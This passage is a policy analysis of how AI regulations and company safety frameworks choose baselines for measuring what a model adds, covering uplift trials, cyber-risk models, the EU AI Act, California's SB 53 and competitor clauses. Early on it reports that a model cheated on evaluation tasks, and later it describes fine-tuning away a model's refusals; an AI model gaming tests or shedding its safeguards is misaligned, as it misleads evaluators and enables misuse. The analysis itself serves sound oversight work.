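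Whether a rule with a threshold of 80% applied would depend on the harness. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, which makes sense for comparing models. But attainable utility concerns the best achievable result, so 99.9% is the better guide to what a well-equipped user could achieve. Hobbhahn and colleagues want simple, uniform conditions and don't ask for the best possible tools, because their method uses only the relative differences between models. A company that provides excellent tools with its model could therefore have much more impact than the model's score suggests.

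Scores also depend on how evaluators treat cheating. METR, which tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated.

The range is this wide because changing the verdict on some long tasks can move the whole estimate. Evaluators who count cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have done the work honestly, but counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. A rule with a threshold of one working week, or 40 hours, would apply under two of the three figures. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours,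 so the two higher figures are good evidence only that the model did well. A regulator could avoid some of this dispute by deciding how to treat cheating before seeing the results.

### Modified models

Developers often fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further. EU law comes closest to a trigger based on change in its treatment of fine-tuning, because the original model provides an obvious baseline.

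According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The company's duties then mostly cover the modification alone, though they are heavier if the original model counted as a systemic risk.

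A third of the original model's training compute is a high threshold. For Llama 3.1 405B it is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could modify the model using nearly four times the compute that went into DeepSeek-V3 and remain below the threshold. If the company can't find out or estimate that compute, the guidelines instead use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, which is much lower in this case. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to spare most fine-tuning, and the guidelines acknowledge that few modifications currently reach it.

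The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute. That makes the test fair to large and small models, but it doesn't separate harmless changes from dangerous ones. A company could use the same amount of compute to teach a model polite customer service or network intrusion. And if officials assess each modification separately, three companies that each add 30% more compute in turn could all stay below the threshold.

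Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the test applies only to these downstream companies. When the original developer trains its own model further, the Commission still considers it the same model, however much it improves. These improvements don't set off this trigger, but the developer of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing those risks throughout the model's life, including as it improves.

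Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, would measure the change in behaviour directly. One option is to compare capability profiles. These come from Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, and give a model's level in four areas:

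- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

Pacchiardi and colleagues add up the absolute differences between the two profiles:

Distance = Σᵢ |originalᵢ − modifiedᵢ|

This is the same calculation as AUP's penalty, with capability levels in place of Q-values, and it also counts losses as much as gains. If a modification raises reasoning by 2 levels and lowers comprehension by 1, the distance is 3. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum to the largest single difference because successive changes in the same direction add up. Two modifications that each raise reasoning by 2 levels give a distance of 4 from the original, so a regulator that kept measuring from the original would notice the combined change.

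The other option is to compare the models' answers question by question. Two models that are each right 80% of the time will often agree by chance, so Pacchiardi and colleagues use a measure called CAPA that corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for two unrelated models. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and we count only the option each model picks. By chance, they would both be right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and pick the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), so they would agree on about 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 90%, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to every option.

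The two methods can easily disagree. A modified model might get different questions right but the same number at each level of difficulty, so its profile stays the same even though many of its answers change. Or it might answer 95 questions exactly as before and solve the five hardest for the first time, in which case few answers have changed but its capability level may have risen a lot.

Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because general-purpose models do many things and profiles depend less on the choice of benchmark. They acknowledge that a profile suits regulators who don't want to count a model as new just because it got better at a few specific tasks. Breaking into networks might be one of those tasks, so a profile could hide the change that matters most for a rule about misuse. Comparing answers on a set of hacking questions would be more sensitive, but CAPA measures only how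 different the answers are, not whether they are better.

A profile can also miss a change in a model's tendencies, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. Suppose a model could help someone attack a hospital network but refuses to, and a company removes the refusals with a little fine-tuning. The model's capabilities are the same, but a novice who uses it can now do much more. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that tendencies can affect a model's risk independently of its capabilities, and suggest adding them to the profile in later work.

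Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered proxies that would be cheaper than testing, including compute, cost and the amount of data. None is reliably linked to behaviour yet. Some fine-tuning methods achieve a given change with far less compute than others, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. They recommend modifying several models by different amounts, measuring how their profiles change, and using a proxy only if it predicts the result. The Commission based its one-third test on the expectation that such a large modification will change a model significantly, and it cites no experiment of this kind. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't propose a better number because they regard the threshold as a policy choice.

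Their framework also leaves out improvements that don't alter the model, such as better prompts, new tools or a different harness. GPT-6 Astra's second score on ARC-AGI-3 was 37 points higher than its first, but the framework would not count the model as modified.

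## Trials and risk models that measure what AI adds

Uplift trials measure how much better people do at a task when they have an AI system, which benchmarks can't measure because they test a model by itself. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give one group the AI, set both groups the same task, and compare their success rates. Because the groups are random, they should otherwise be alike, so a large difference is probably due to the AI.

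No other method comes closer than a controlled trial to measuring a change in what people can achieve. The trial measures participants' success rate, and the baseline is whatever the control group is allowed to use. A regulator would need to add only a threshold, provided the result was precise enough to compare with it.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people with very little laboratory experience do biology that has both beneficial and dangerous uses. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks in a real laboratory. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers.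 The other 76 had the internet but no language models. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five people without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The low success rates made the trial much less informative than Hong and colleagues had hoped. They had planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. At the control group's actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

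The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62.

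Suppose a rule applies when AI multiplies novices' success by 1.5, or by 2. The interval includes both figures. It also includes 1, which would mean that AI has no effect. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the interval implies roughly the following:

| Threshold | Probability that the true ratio is higher | If the regulator must be 95% sure the model exceeds it | If the developer must be 95% sure the model doesn't |
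|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 41% | Rule doesn't apply | Rule applies |
| 2 | 13% | Rule doesn't apply | Rule applies |
| 3 | 1% | Rule doesn't apply | Rule doesn't apply |

(The same curve gives an 85% probability that AI helps at all, very close to the 85.5% that Hong and colleagues report.)

With a threshold of 1.5 or 2, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If the estimate stayed the same and the number of participants were the only source of uncertainty, ruling out a ratio of 2 would take about three times as many people as the trial had, and ruling out 1.5 would take about seventy times as many, or 11,000 people.

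The same trial is more conclusive about the change in success rate measured in percentage points. For the core sequence, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 7. A regulator with a threshold of 10 points could reasonably conclude that these models didn't meet it. Few people succeeded in either group, so AI could have doubled the success rate and still added only a few points.

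The result also depends on what counts as success. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the AI group. AI use would show no gain on the core sequence under a rule that counts only finished work, but it probably would under one that counts partial progress.

Participants could read online forums but couldn't post questions, send messages or email anyone. Outside the trial, a novice without AI could ask an expert for help, so comparison with the control group may overstate what AI adds to the resources people already have.

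However, the AI group probably didn't get the most out of its models. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the trial, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and it is even weaker evidence about the stronger models companies have released since.

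### When people won't work without AI

Software development is much easier to study than laboratory biology because the participants already have the skills and equipment. In METR's first trial, with data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI tools, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

Access to an AI tool can't reduce a developer's attainable utility, because a developer who acts as well as possible can ignore an unhelpful tool. The slowdown shows how far real behaviour can be from the best available plan. A regulator measuring attainable utility should therefore treat a negative result as a sign of chance or poor use, not as proof that the tool is harmless.

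METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Developers returning from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for new recruits, so both results are consistent with no change.

According to METR (2026), these estimates are unreliable because many more developers had declined to take part, not wanting to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI have the most to lose from being in a control group, so their absence probably makes the measured benefit too small. For example, if AI saves 50 developers 40% of their time and saves another 50 nothing, the average saving is 20%. If 40 of those who benefit decline to take part, the average among the remaining 60 is about 7%.

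METR, quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, says that AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much. Asking people isn't a good substitute for a control group. METR found that developers' own estimates of their speed can be quite unreliable. In the biology trial, the control group became more convinced over time that AI would have helped them, while the group with AI became less convinced that it was helping.

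Some trials can still recruit participants without much difficulty. Hong and colleagues found 153 novices who agreed to have their access to AI decided at random, and only four people in the control group reported using it. But that was in mid-2025, and few of the participants had done this kind of work before, with or without AI. A trial with professional programmers or security experts would probably have more trouble.

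This complicates a rule with a pre-AI baseline. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to be in the control group, and those who do will be less like everyone else. The bias could also go the other way. People who are used to AI may be out of practice at working without it, which would weaken the control group and make a new model look better than it is.

A regulator could keep the control results from an old trial and compare every new model with them. That avoids recruiting anyone to work without AI, but the comparison is no longer randomized, and the new participants may differ from the old ones in education or motivation. The regulator could instead give the control group an older model. Most people would probably accept that, but the trial would then have a post-AI baseline and would measure what the new model adds over the older one rather than over no AI.

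### Estimating harm with and without AI

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that nobody could run a realistic trial of state hackers attacking espionage targets. A trial also can't measure a model that doesn't exist yet.

They use a quantitative risk model instead, which is a set of estimates of how an attack leads to harm. The method comes from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and divides the harm from one type of attack into four factors:

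Expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Researchers estimate each factor for a world without AI, mostly from past cases. They then change the factors that AI affects, calculate the total again, and subtract the first total from the second. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 240 |
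| Attempts per attacker each year | 10 | 12 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 6% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected yearly harm | $100 million | $207 million |

AI adds $107 million in harm a year. Each factor rises by only 20%, but together these increases more than double the harm. An uplift trial would measure only the chance of success, which rises by one percentage point.

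An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of each step. With three steps that succeed 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, the attack succeeds 4.5% of the time. If AI raises the first step from 90% to 100%, attacks succeed about a tenth more often, but if it raises the last step from 10% to 20%, they succeed twice as often. A risk model can show which abilities are worth testing and where defenders should spend their money.

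This approach doesn't need anyone to work without AI today. Murray and colleagues take their baseline mostly from records covering the previous two or three years, before criminals used AI widely. But those records are poor because attackers rarely publish their failures and companies often keep quiet about break-ins, so even the baseline depends partly on judgement.

### Where expert judgement enters

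Risk modellers first have to judge which attacks to model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* lists attackers, targets and methods that could be combined in 560 ways. Murray and colleagues model nine of these, from amateur phishing to state espionage. They favour attacks that have been common in the past, so their selection could easily miss attacks that only AI makes possible.

A security expert then reviews each baseline, and the researchers usually accept the suggested changes. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the researchers once sent an expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the expert objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but they tested only one expert.

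Estimating how much AI changes each factor is the hardest part, because no data directly connect benchmark scores with crime. Researchers ask experts to imagine that a certain benchmark task is the hardest a model can do, and to estimate the probability that a criminal group with that model would succeed at a particular step. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. A computer repeatedly draws values from the resulting ranges and combines them into a distribution for the total harm.

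This takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts. Nine agreed to take part, and they worked on only one of the nine risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts.

They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware model to compare their estimates with those of the human experts. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but those of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences multiply, so the two groups' estimates of how much AI increases total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. A regulator applying a rule based on these estimates could reach opposite verdicts depending on which group it asked.

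In seven of the nine models, the estimated risk is higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. It is lower in the other two, which cover ransomware against large companies and state espionage. One reason is that the simulated experts predicted that AI tools could mislead or hinder skilled attackers. Another is that their ranges were sometimes much narrower than the baseline's, which can lower the average even when the best guess rises.

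The formula Murray and colleagues use for quantities shows how this can happen:

Average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline has a lowest value of 5 attackers, a best guess of 10 and a highest value of 75, which gives a weighted average of 20. With AI, the three values are 6, 12 and 18, so the weighted average is 12. The best guess has risen by a fifth, but the average has fallen by 40%, so AI appears to reduce the number of attackers. If a rule relied on this average, the error could hide a real increase.

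The models also leave out defenders' responses and assume that attackers can get around an AI company's safeguards, which could make the estimates too high. Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They see more value in using the models to make comparisons, such as which steps of an attack AI helps with most, and to help experts find exactly where they disagree.

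A numerical prediction can also be shown to be wrong, which is hard to do with a vague claim that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage hardly changes, something in the model needs fixing. It is harder to conclude from a rise in attacks that the model was right, because AI and cybercrime are both changing quickly and the rise could have several causes.

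### Relative and absolute increases

In the example, AI adds $107 million a year, a rise of 107%. Koessler and colleagues argue that where AI adds to an existing risk, rules should generally use the added risk and state it in absolute terms. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If heart attacks kill 100,000 people a year in a country and sharks kill one, the first rise means 5,000 more deaths a year and the second means one more every twenty years.

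Absolute measures don't suit every rule, though. In the four-task example, a relative measure made more sense for a criminal who can keep trying. A small rise in percentage points can also be very serious if the harm is large enough. If AI raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the rise would be only a hundredth of a percentage point, but it would add 100 expected deaths a year. The argument for absolute measures is strongest when the rule measures harm, because harm already includes how often people try and how much damage they do.

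An absolute increase still needs a baseline, and Koessler and colleagues consider it unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whose. Companies' policies differ on this too. A company might even want to include systems it expects competitors to release. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

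### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk threshold, the amount of added risk a company has decided is acceptable, to help set capability thresholds. The company would use a risk model to estimate the risk at each level of capability, and set the capability threshold where the estimate exceeds the risk threshold.

Suppose the limit is $50 million of added harm a year, and experts have estimated the harm from models that can solve increasingly hard hacking tasks:

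| Hardest task the model can solve | Added harm per year | If the experts' estimates are three times as high |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | $5 million | $15 million |
| Level 2 | $20 million | $60 million |
| Level 3 | $40 million | $120 million |
| Level 4 | $90 million | $270 million |
| Level 5 | $300 million | $900 million |

The capability threshold belongs at level 4. Once it is set, the company only has to run the hacking tasks on each new model, which takes much less work than estimating harm each time. But if the harm estimates are three times as high, the threshold belongs at level 2, and the human and simulated experts sometimes disagreed by more than a factor of three.

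Even so, this has advantages over choosing a capability threshold directly. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies mostly ask whether an ability could cause a disaster and pay less attention to how likely that is. This can make thresholds too strict, for example when few criminals want to use the ability or society is well prepared. It can also lead a company to accept far more risk from one ability than from another without noticing. If the company measures hacking and biological risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, it can compare them.

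The limit has to match the amount of risk it covers. If a regulator allows $50 million of added harm for each of the nine cyber models, it allows $450 million in total. Koessler and colleagues give an example from American rocket launches, which used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers. When the industry combined the three limits, it set the new one at 100 in a million, close to the old total of 90.

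Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it estimates is acceptable. But it gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, which is easy to do when so much depends on judgement. For this reason, and because the estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A company that crosses one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

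They also suggest asking different experts about different steps of an attack, which would make it harder for any one expert to steer the total estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* keeps the same experts throughout, because estimating one factor helps them estimate the next. That is probably better for research, but a regulator checking a developer's figures has more reason to use different experts for different steps.

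## The baselines written into laws and company frameworks

Legislators and AI companies chose their baselines before good trials or risk models existed, and few of them used the word "baseline". The EU's AI Act compares a model with the most advanced models of the day. One clause of California's frontier AI law compares it with what people can find without any AI model. Some companies use two baselines in their policies. They judge how dangerous a model is by comparing it with the tools of a past year, then look at competitors to decide how much protection it needs.

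### The EU's moving definition and fixed number

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk", which brings heavier duties, if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The Commission describes these as the most advanced "at any given point in time", so the baseline rises as new models improve on them.

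This is an unusual post-AI baseline because the rule doesn't measure how much a model adds to what people can already do. A model that only matches the best one on the market adds nothing, but it still counts as having high-impact capabilities.

The Act's definition of systemic risk is also a poor fit for a rule about change, because such a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Suppose only the three best models can guide a novice through a hospital break-in this year, and twenty ordinary models can do it next year. The danger to hospitals will have grown, but it will be harder to call that danger specific to the most advanced models.

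Article 51 also presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP meets the definition. This threshold stays fixed until someone amends it, so it fits the definition less well as models advance. A model that was near the frontier in 2024 may be well behind it two years later, but the presumption still covers it unless its provider rebuts it. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, points out that the Commission has wide discretion over which models count as the most advanced, and that a provider can't rebut the presumption merely by showing that it has reduced the risk.

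*Recital 111* of the EU AI Act calls 10²⁵ FLOP an initial threshold, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. Whether to raise or lower it depends on which models the regulator wants to catch. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a quarter, while the largest training runs become ten times bigger. A regulator would lower the threshold to 2.5 × 10²⁴ to keep catching the abilities that once took 10²⁵ FLOP, but would probably raise it to about 10²⁶, forty times the lower figure, to catch only the most advanced models. The definition in Article 3(64) favours raising the threshold, though a regulator concerned with what novices can do would want to lower it.

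The Commission does not appear to have done either. The amendments that took effect in July 2026 mostly concern other parts of the Act, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that they don't suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Whether a model is above the threshold now has real consequences, because the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can also demand documents, run its own evaluations and order corrective steps.

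### A protein model as a test case

The European Commission can designate a model that is below 10²⁵ FLOP. The criteria in *Annex XIII* of the EU AI Act include the model's size, training data, compute, kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact through its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. In its answers about AI agents, the Commission adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

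ESM3, a protein-design model released in 2024, is a hard case for these criteria because whether its capabilities look high-impact depends on which models the Commission compares it with. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, put its training compute at about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the presumption's threshold. ESM3 is very limited next to the best chatbots, since it can't write an email or fix a program, but it was among the most advanced models of biological sequences when it came out. The second comparison is relevant because Annex XIII also refers to the state of the art for each kind of input and output, and gives biological sequences as an example.

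The Commission reaches that question only if ESM3 is a general-purpose model, because Article 51 covers no others. Such a model must show significant generality and perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 can work with a protein's sequence, structure and function. A supporter of designation could call these distinct tasks, while an opponent could reasonably say that they are all one subject. The Commission's guidelines favour the opponent, because their indicative test is whether a model can generate language, or images or video from text.

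A rule based on attainable utility could skip the argument about generality. It would compare what a trained biologist could do with ESM3 and with older protein-design software, then make the same comparison for a novice, who might gain nothing. ESM3 could easily fail to meet the trigger, but a regulator would at least have examined the ability it was worried about, which the generality requirement may prevent.

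### A safe model as the baseline

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers companies a voluntary way to comply with these duties. Unlike the laws, it uses an earlier model already considered safe enough as a baseline.

The Code calls this a safe reference model. To qualify as one for a particular risk, a model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The company must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards to make a comparison, which is easy for its own models and usually hard for a competitor's. There must also be no other good reason to think the risk is unacceptable.

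A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick, relevant benchmarks, allowing for a negligible margin of error. There must also be no known difference between the two that would make the new model riskier. The company can then do less testing, and in particular doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk.

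Suppose a company's reference model and its new model each get into 20% of practice networks, but the new model runs at half the price. The new model could qualify on this benchmark. One that got into 23% would generally have to go through the fuller process. The reference model stays the same and the permitted increase is roughly zero, whereas a rule that allowed an increase of 3 points each time would let the next model reach 26% and the one after that 29%.

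The weak point is the exemption for older models. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, provided that nobody has good grounds to think it unsafe. The older model may not have been safe enough to begin with, which is the usual weakness of a starting-state baseline. The method also relies on quick benchmarks, so it could miss the added risk from a new model that scores the same as the old one but is much easier for a novice to use, or is half the price and so might be used by more criminals.

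### California's comparison with a world without models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year have heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the EU's threshold and below California's. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar compute and revenue thresholds.

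None of these figures measures a change, so none needs a baseline. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does contain one. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one in which the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. It sets a baseline by excluding the risk from information the model provides if that information is already public, in a substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks).

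This exclusion works as a pre-AI baseline. A developer can defend itself by pointing out that a recipe is in a library book, but not by pointing to another company's chatbot. Even if ten competitors had already released models that explain how to make a toxin, the developer would still have to count the same explanation as a risk from its own model.

However, the exclusion isn't tied to a particular year, and people post a great deal of AI output online. If someone asks a chatbot how to make the toxin and posts the answer on a public forum, the forum might count, on a literal reading, as a source other than a foundation model. The pre-AI baseline would then gradually come to include AI output. A court or regulator could avoid this by asking where the information originally came from, but that will often be impossible to find out.

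The exclusion also applies to information, but attainable utility depends on what people can do with that information. Textbooks might contain every fact a novice needs to grow a virus, spread over many chapters that the novice doesn't know how to find or combine. A model that selects the right facts, puts them in order and explains why an attempt failed could make a large difference without revealing anything new. SB 53 probably doesn't exclude this help, since the textbooks don't contain it in a substantially similar form. But a developer that checks each sentence of an answer against the internet could easily conclude that the model adds nothing.

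### Two baselines in one company framework

Companies' safety frameworks are closer to an impact-based rule than the laws are, because many of their thresholds refer to uplift. The frameworks also vary a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that they differ in how they define risk tiers and thresholds, how often companies test, and how much room they leave between a test result and the threshold.

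The Frontier Model Forum explains that frameworks usually have two kinds of threshold. Companies use capability thresholds to decide whether a model needs closer assessment and stronger safeguards. They use thresholds for the remaining risk to decide whether the model, with its safeguards, is safe enough to release or train further. A company can use a different baseline for each kind.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has some of the clearest baselines for abilities. A model reaches the "High" level for biology if it meaningfully helps novices create a known threat, compared with what they could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, so the 2021 baseline is pre-AI for most purposes.

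OpenAI's framework uses 2024 as the baseline for AI that improves AI. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to what they had in 2024. One sign of the "Critical" level is that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example) and that this pace continues for several months.

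That last comparison has everything an impact-based rule needs: a quantity (the speed of research), a baseline (2024) and a threshold (five times as fast). 2024 isn't a pre-AI baseline, since researchers already used AI to write code then, and somebody has to decide what counts as a generation. But an outsider with the company's records could check whether the threshold had been met, which they couldn't do with a phrase like "meaningful help".

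A rule that measures change from a baseline fixed at a particular year becomes an ordinary capability threshold once the control result is known. If novices with the tools of 2021 succeed 5% of the time, and the threshold is an increase of 10 percentage points, the rule applies whenever novices with the new model succeed more than 15% of the time. As models improve, the rule will come to apply to nearly every new one, so no one can use it to decide which of next year's models deserves the most attention.

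The table summarizes six companies' frameworks as of October 2025. The details come from the Frontier Model Forum and Williams and colleagues, except for OpenAI's dated comparisons.

| Company | What it compared a model with | What a competitor's model could change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The world of 2023, for the initial assessment | It could require weaker safeguards |
| OpenAI | Tools of 2021 for biology, research in 2024 for self-improvement | It could require weaker safeguards, under several conditions |
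| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models, when setting security levels | It could recommend weaker security |
| Meta | Existing tools, including other frontier models | The new model might not reach the threshold at all |
| Microsoft | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | The measured uplift could be smaller |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Unclear, since "tools" may or may not include models |

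Companies are already revising some of these texts. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI also planned to revise its rules, so the comparisons with 2021 and 2024 may not last.

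*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's test, which is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Williams and colleagues found the explanation in an appendix, where a model reaches the critical level only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Suppose a terrorist cannot build a weapon until two companies release equally capable models in the same week, either of which is enough. Neither model reaches the critical level, because the attack would still be possible with the other.

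Courts have faced this problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator can truthfully claim that the worker would have become ill even without exposure at that mine. In some jurisdictions, courts hold all the operators liable anyway, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for an illness they all helped to cause. A regulator could similarly ignore other models and ask whether a model combined with pre-AI tools would be enough for the attack.

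### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it, and only in consultation with governments. Williams and colleagues show that this exception grew. From October 2024, the company could consider weaker safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

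OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, with stricter conditions. To weaken its safeguards, it must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim.

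The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework allowed lower security for a model whose abilities were similar to those of widely available models that had not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks. The September version changed the comparison to publicly available models with weaker security. It also removed an earlier statement that Google DeepMind's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

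These clauses partly undo the fixed pre-AI baselines in Anthropic's and OpenAI's capability thresholds, because they make the required safeguards depend on a post-AI baseline. The new model in the earlier practice-network example added 23 points over a pre-AI baseline, so it crosses a threshold of 10 and needs strong safeguards. But if the best existing model is almost as capable and has weak safeguards, the new model's developer can argue that its safeguards prevent very little harm and may be relaxed.

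OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it sets only a weak limit. Suppose company A's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and company B's stop 95%. Company C then releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 60%. A and B could both weaken their safeguards to 65% and still be more protective than C. At A, the share of dangerous requests that get through would rise from 1% to 35%. If C later weakened its safeguards to 40%, A and B could weaken theirs again. Preventing this decline would depend mostly on OpenAI's other condition, about the overall risk of severe harm.

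Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply that condition reliably. A company would have to find out what its competitor's model can do, when testing its own model is already hard. It would also have to know how good the competitor's safeguards are, some of which may be secret or invisible from outside. A company under commercial pressure is likely to err in its own favour by overrating the capabilities of the competitor's model and underrating its safeguards.

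Even with perfect information, if a company weakened its own safeguards, the total risk of misuse would stay the same only if criminals knew about the other, less protected model and could easily switch to it. A terrorist may never have heard of an obscure open-weight model, or may not have the hardware to run it, but probably already has an account with a famous chatbot. The two models would also have to be no more useful together than apart, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely because models have different strengths.

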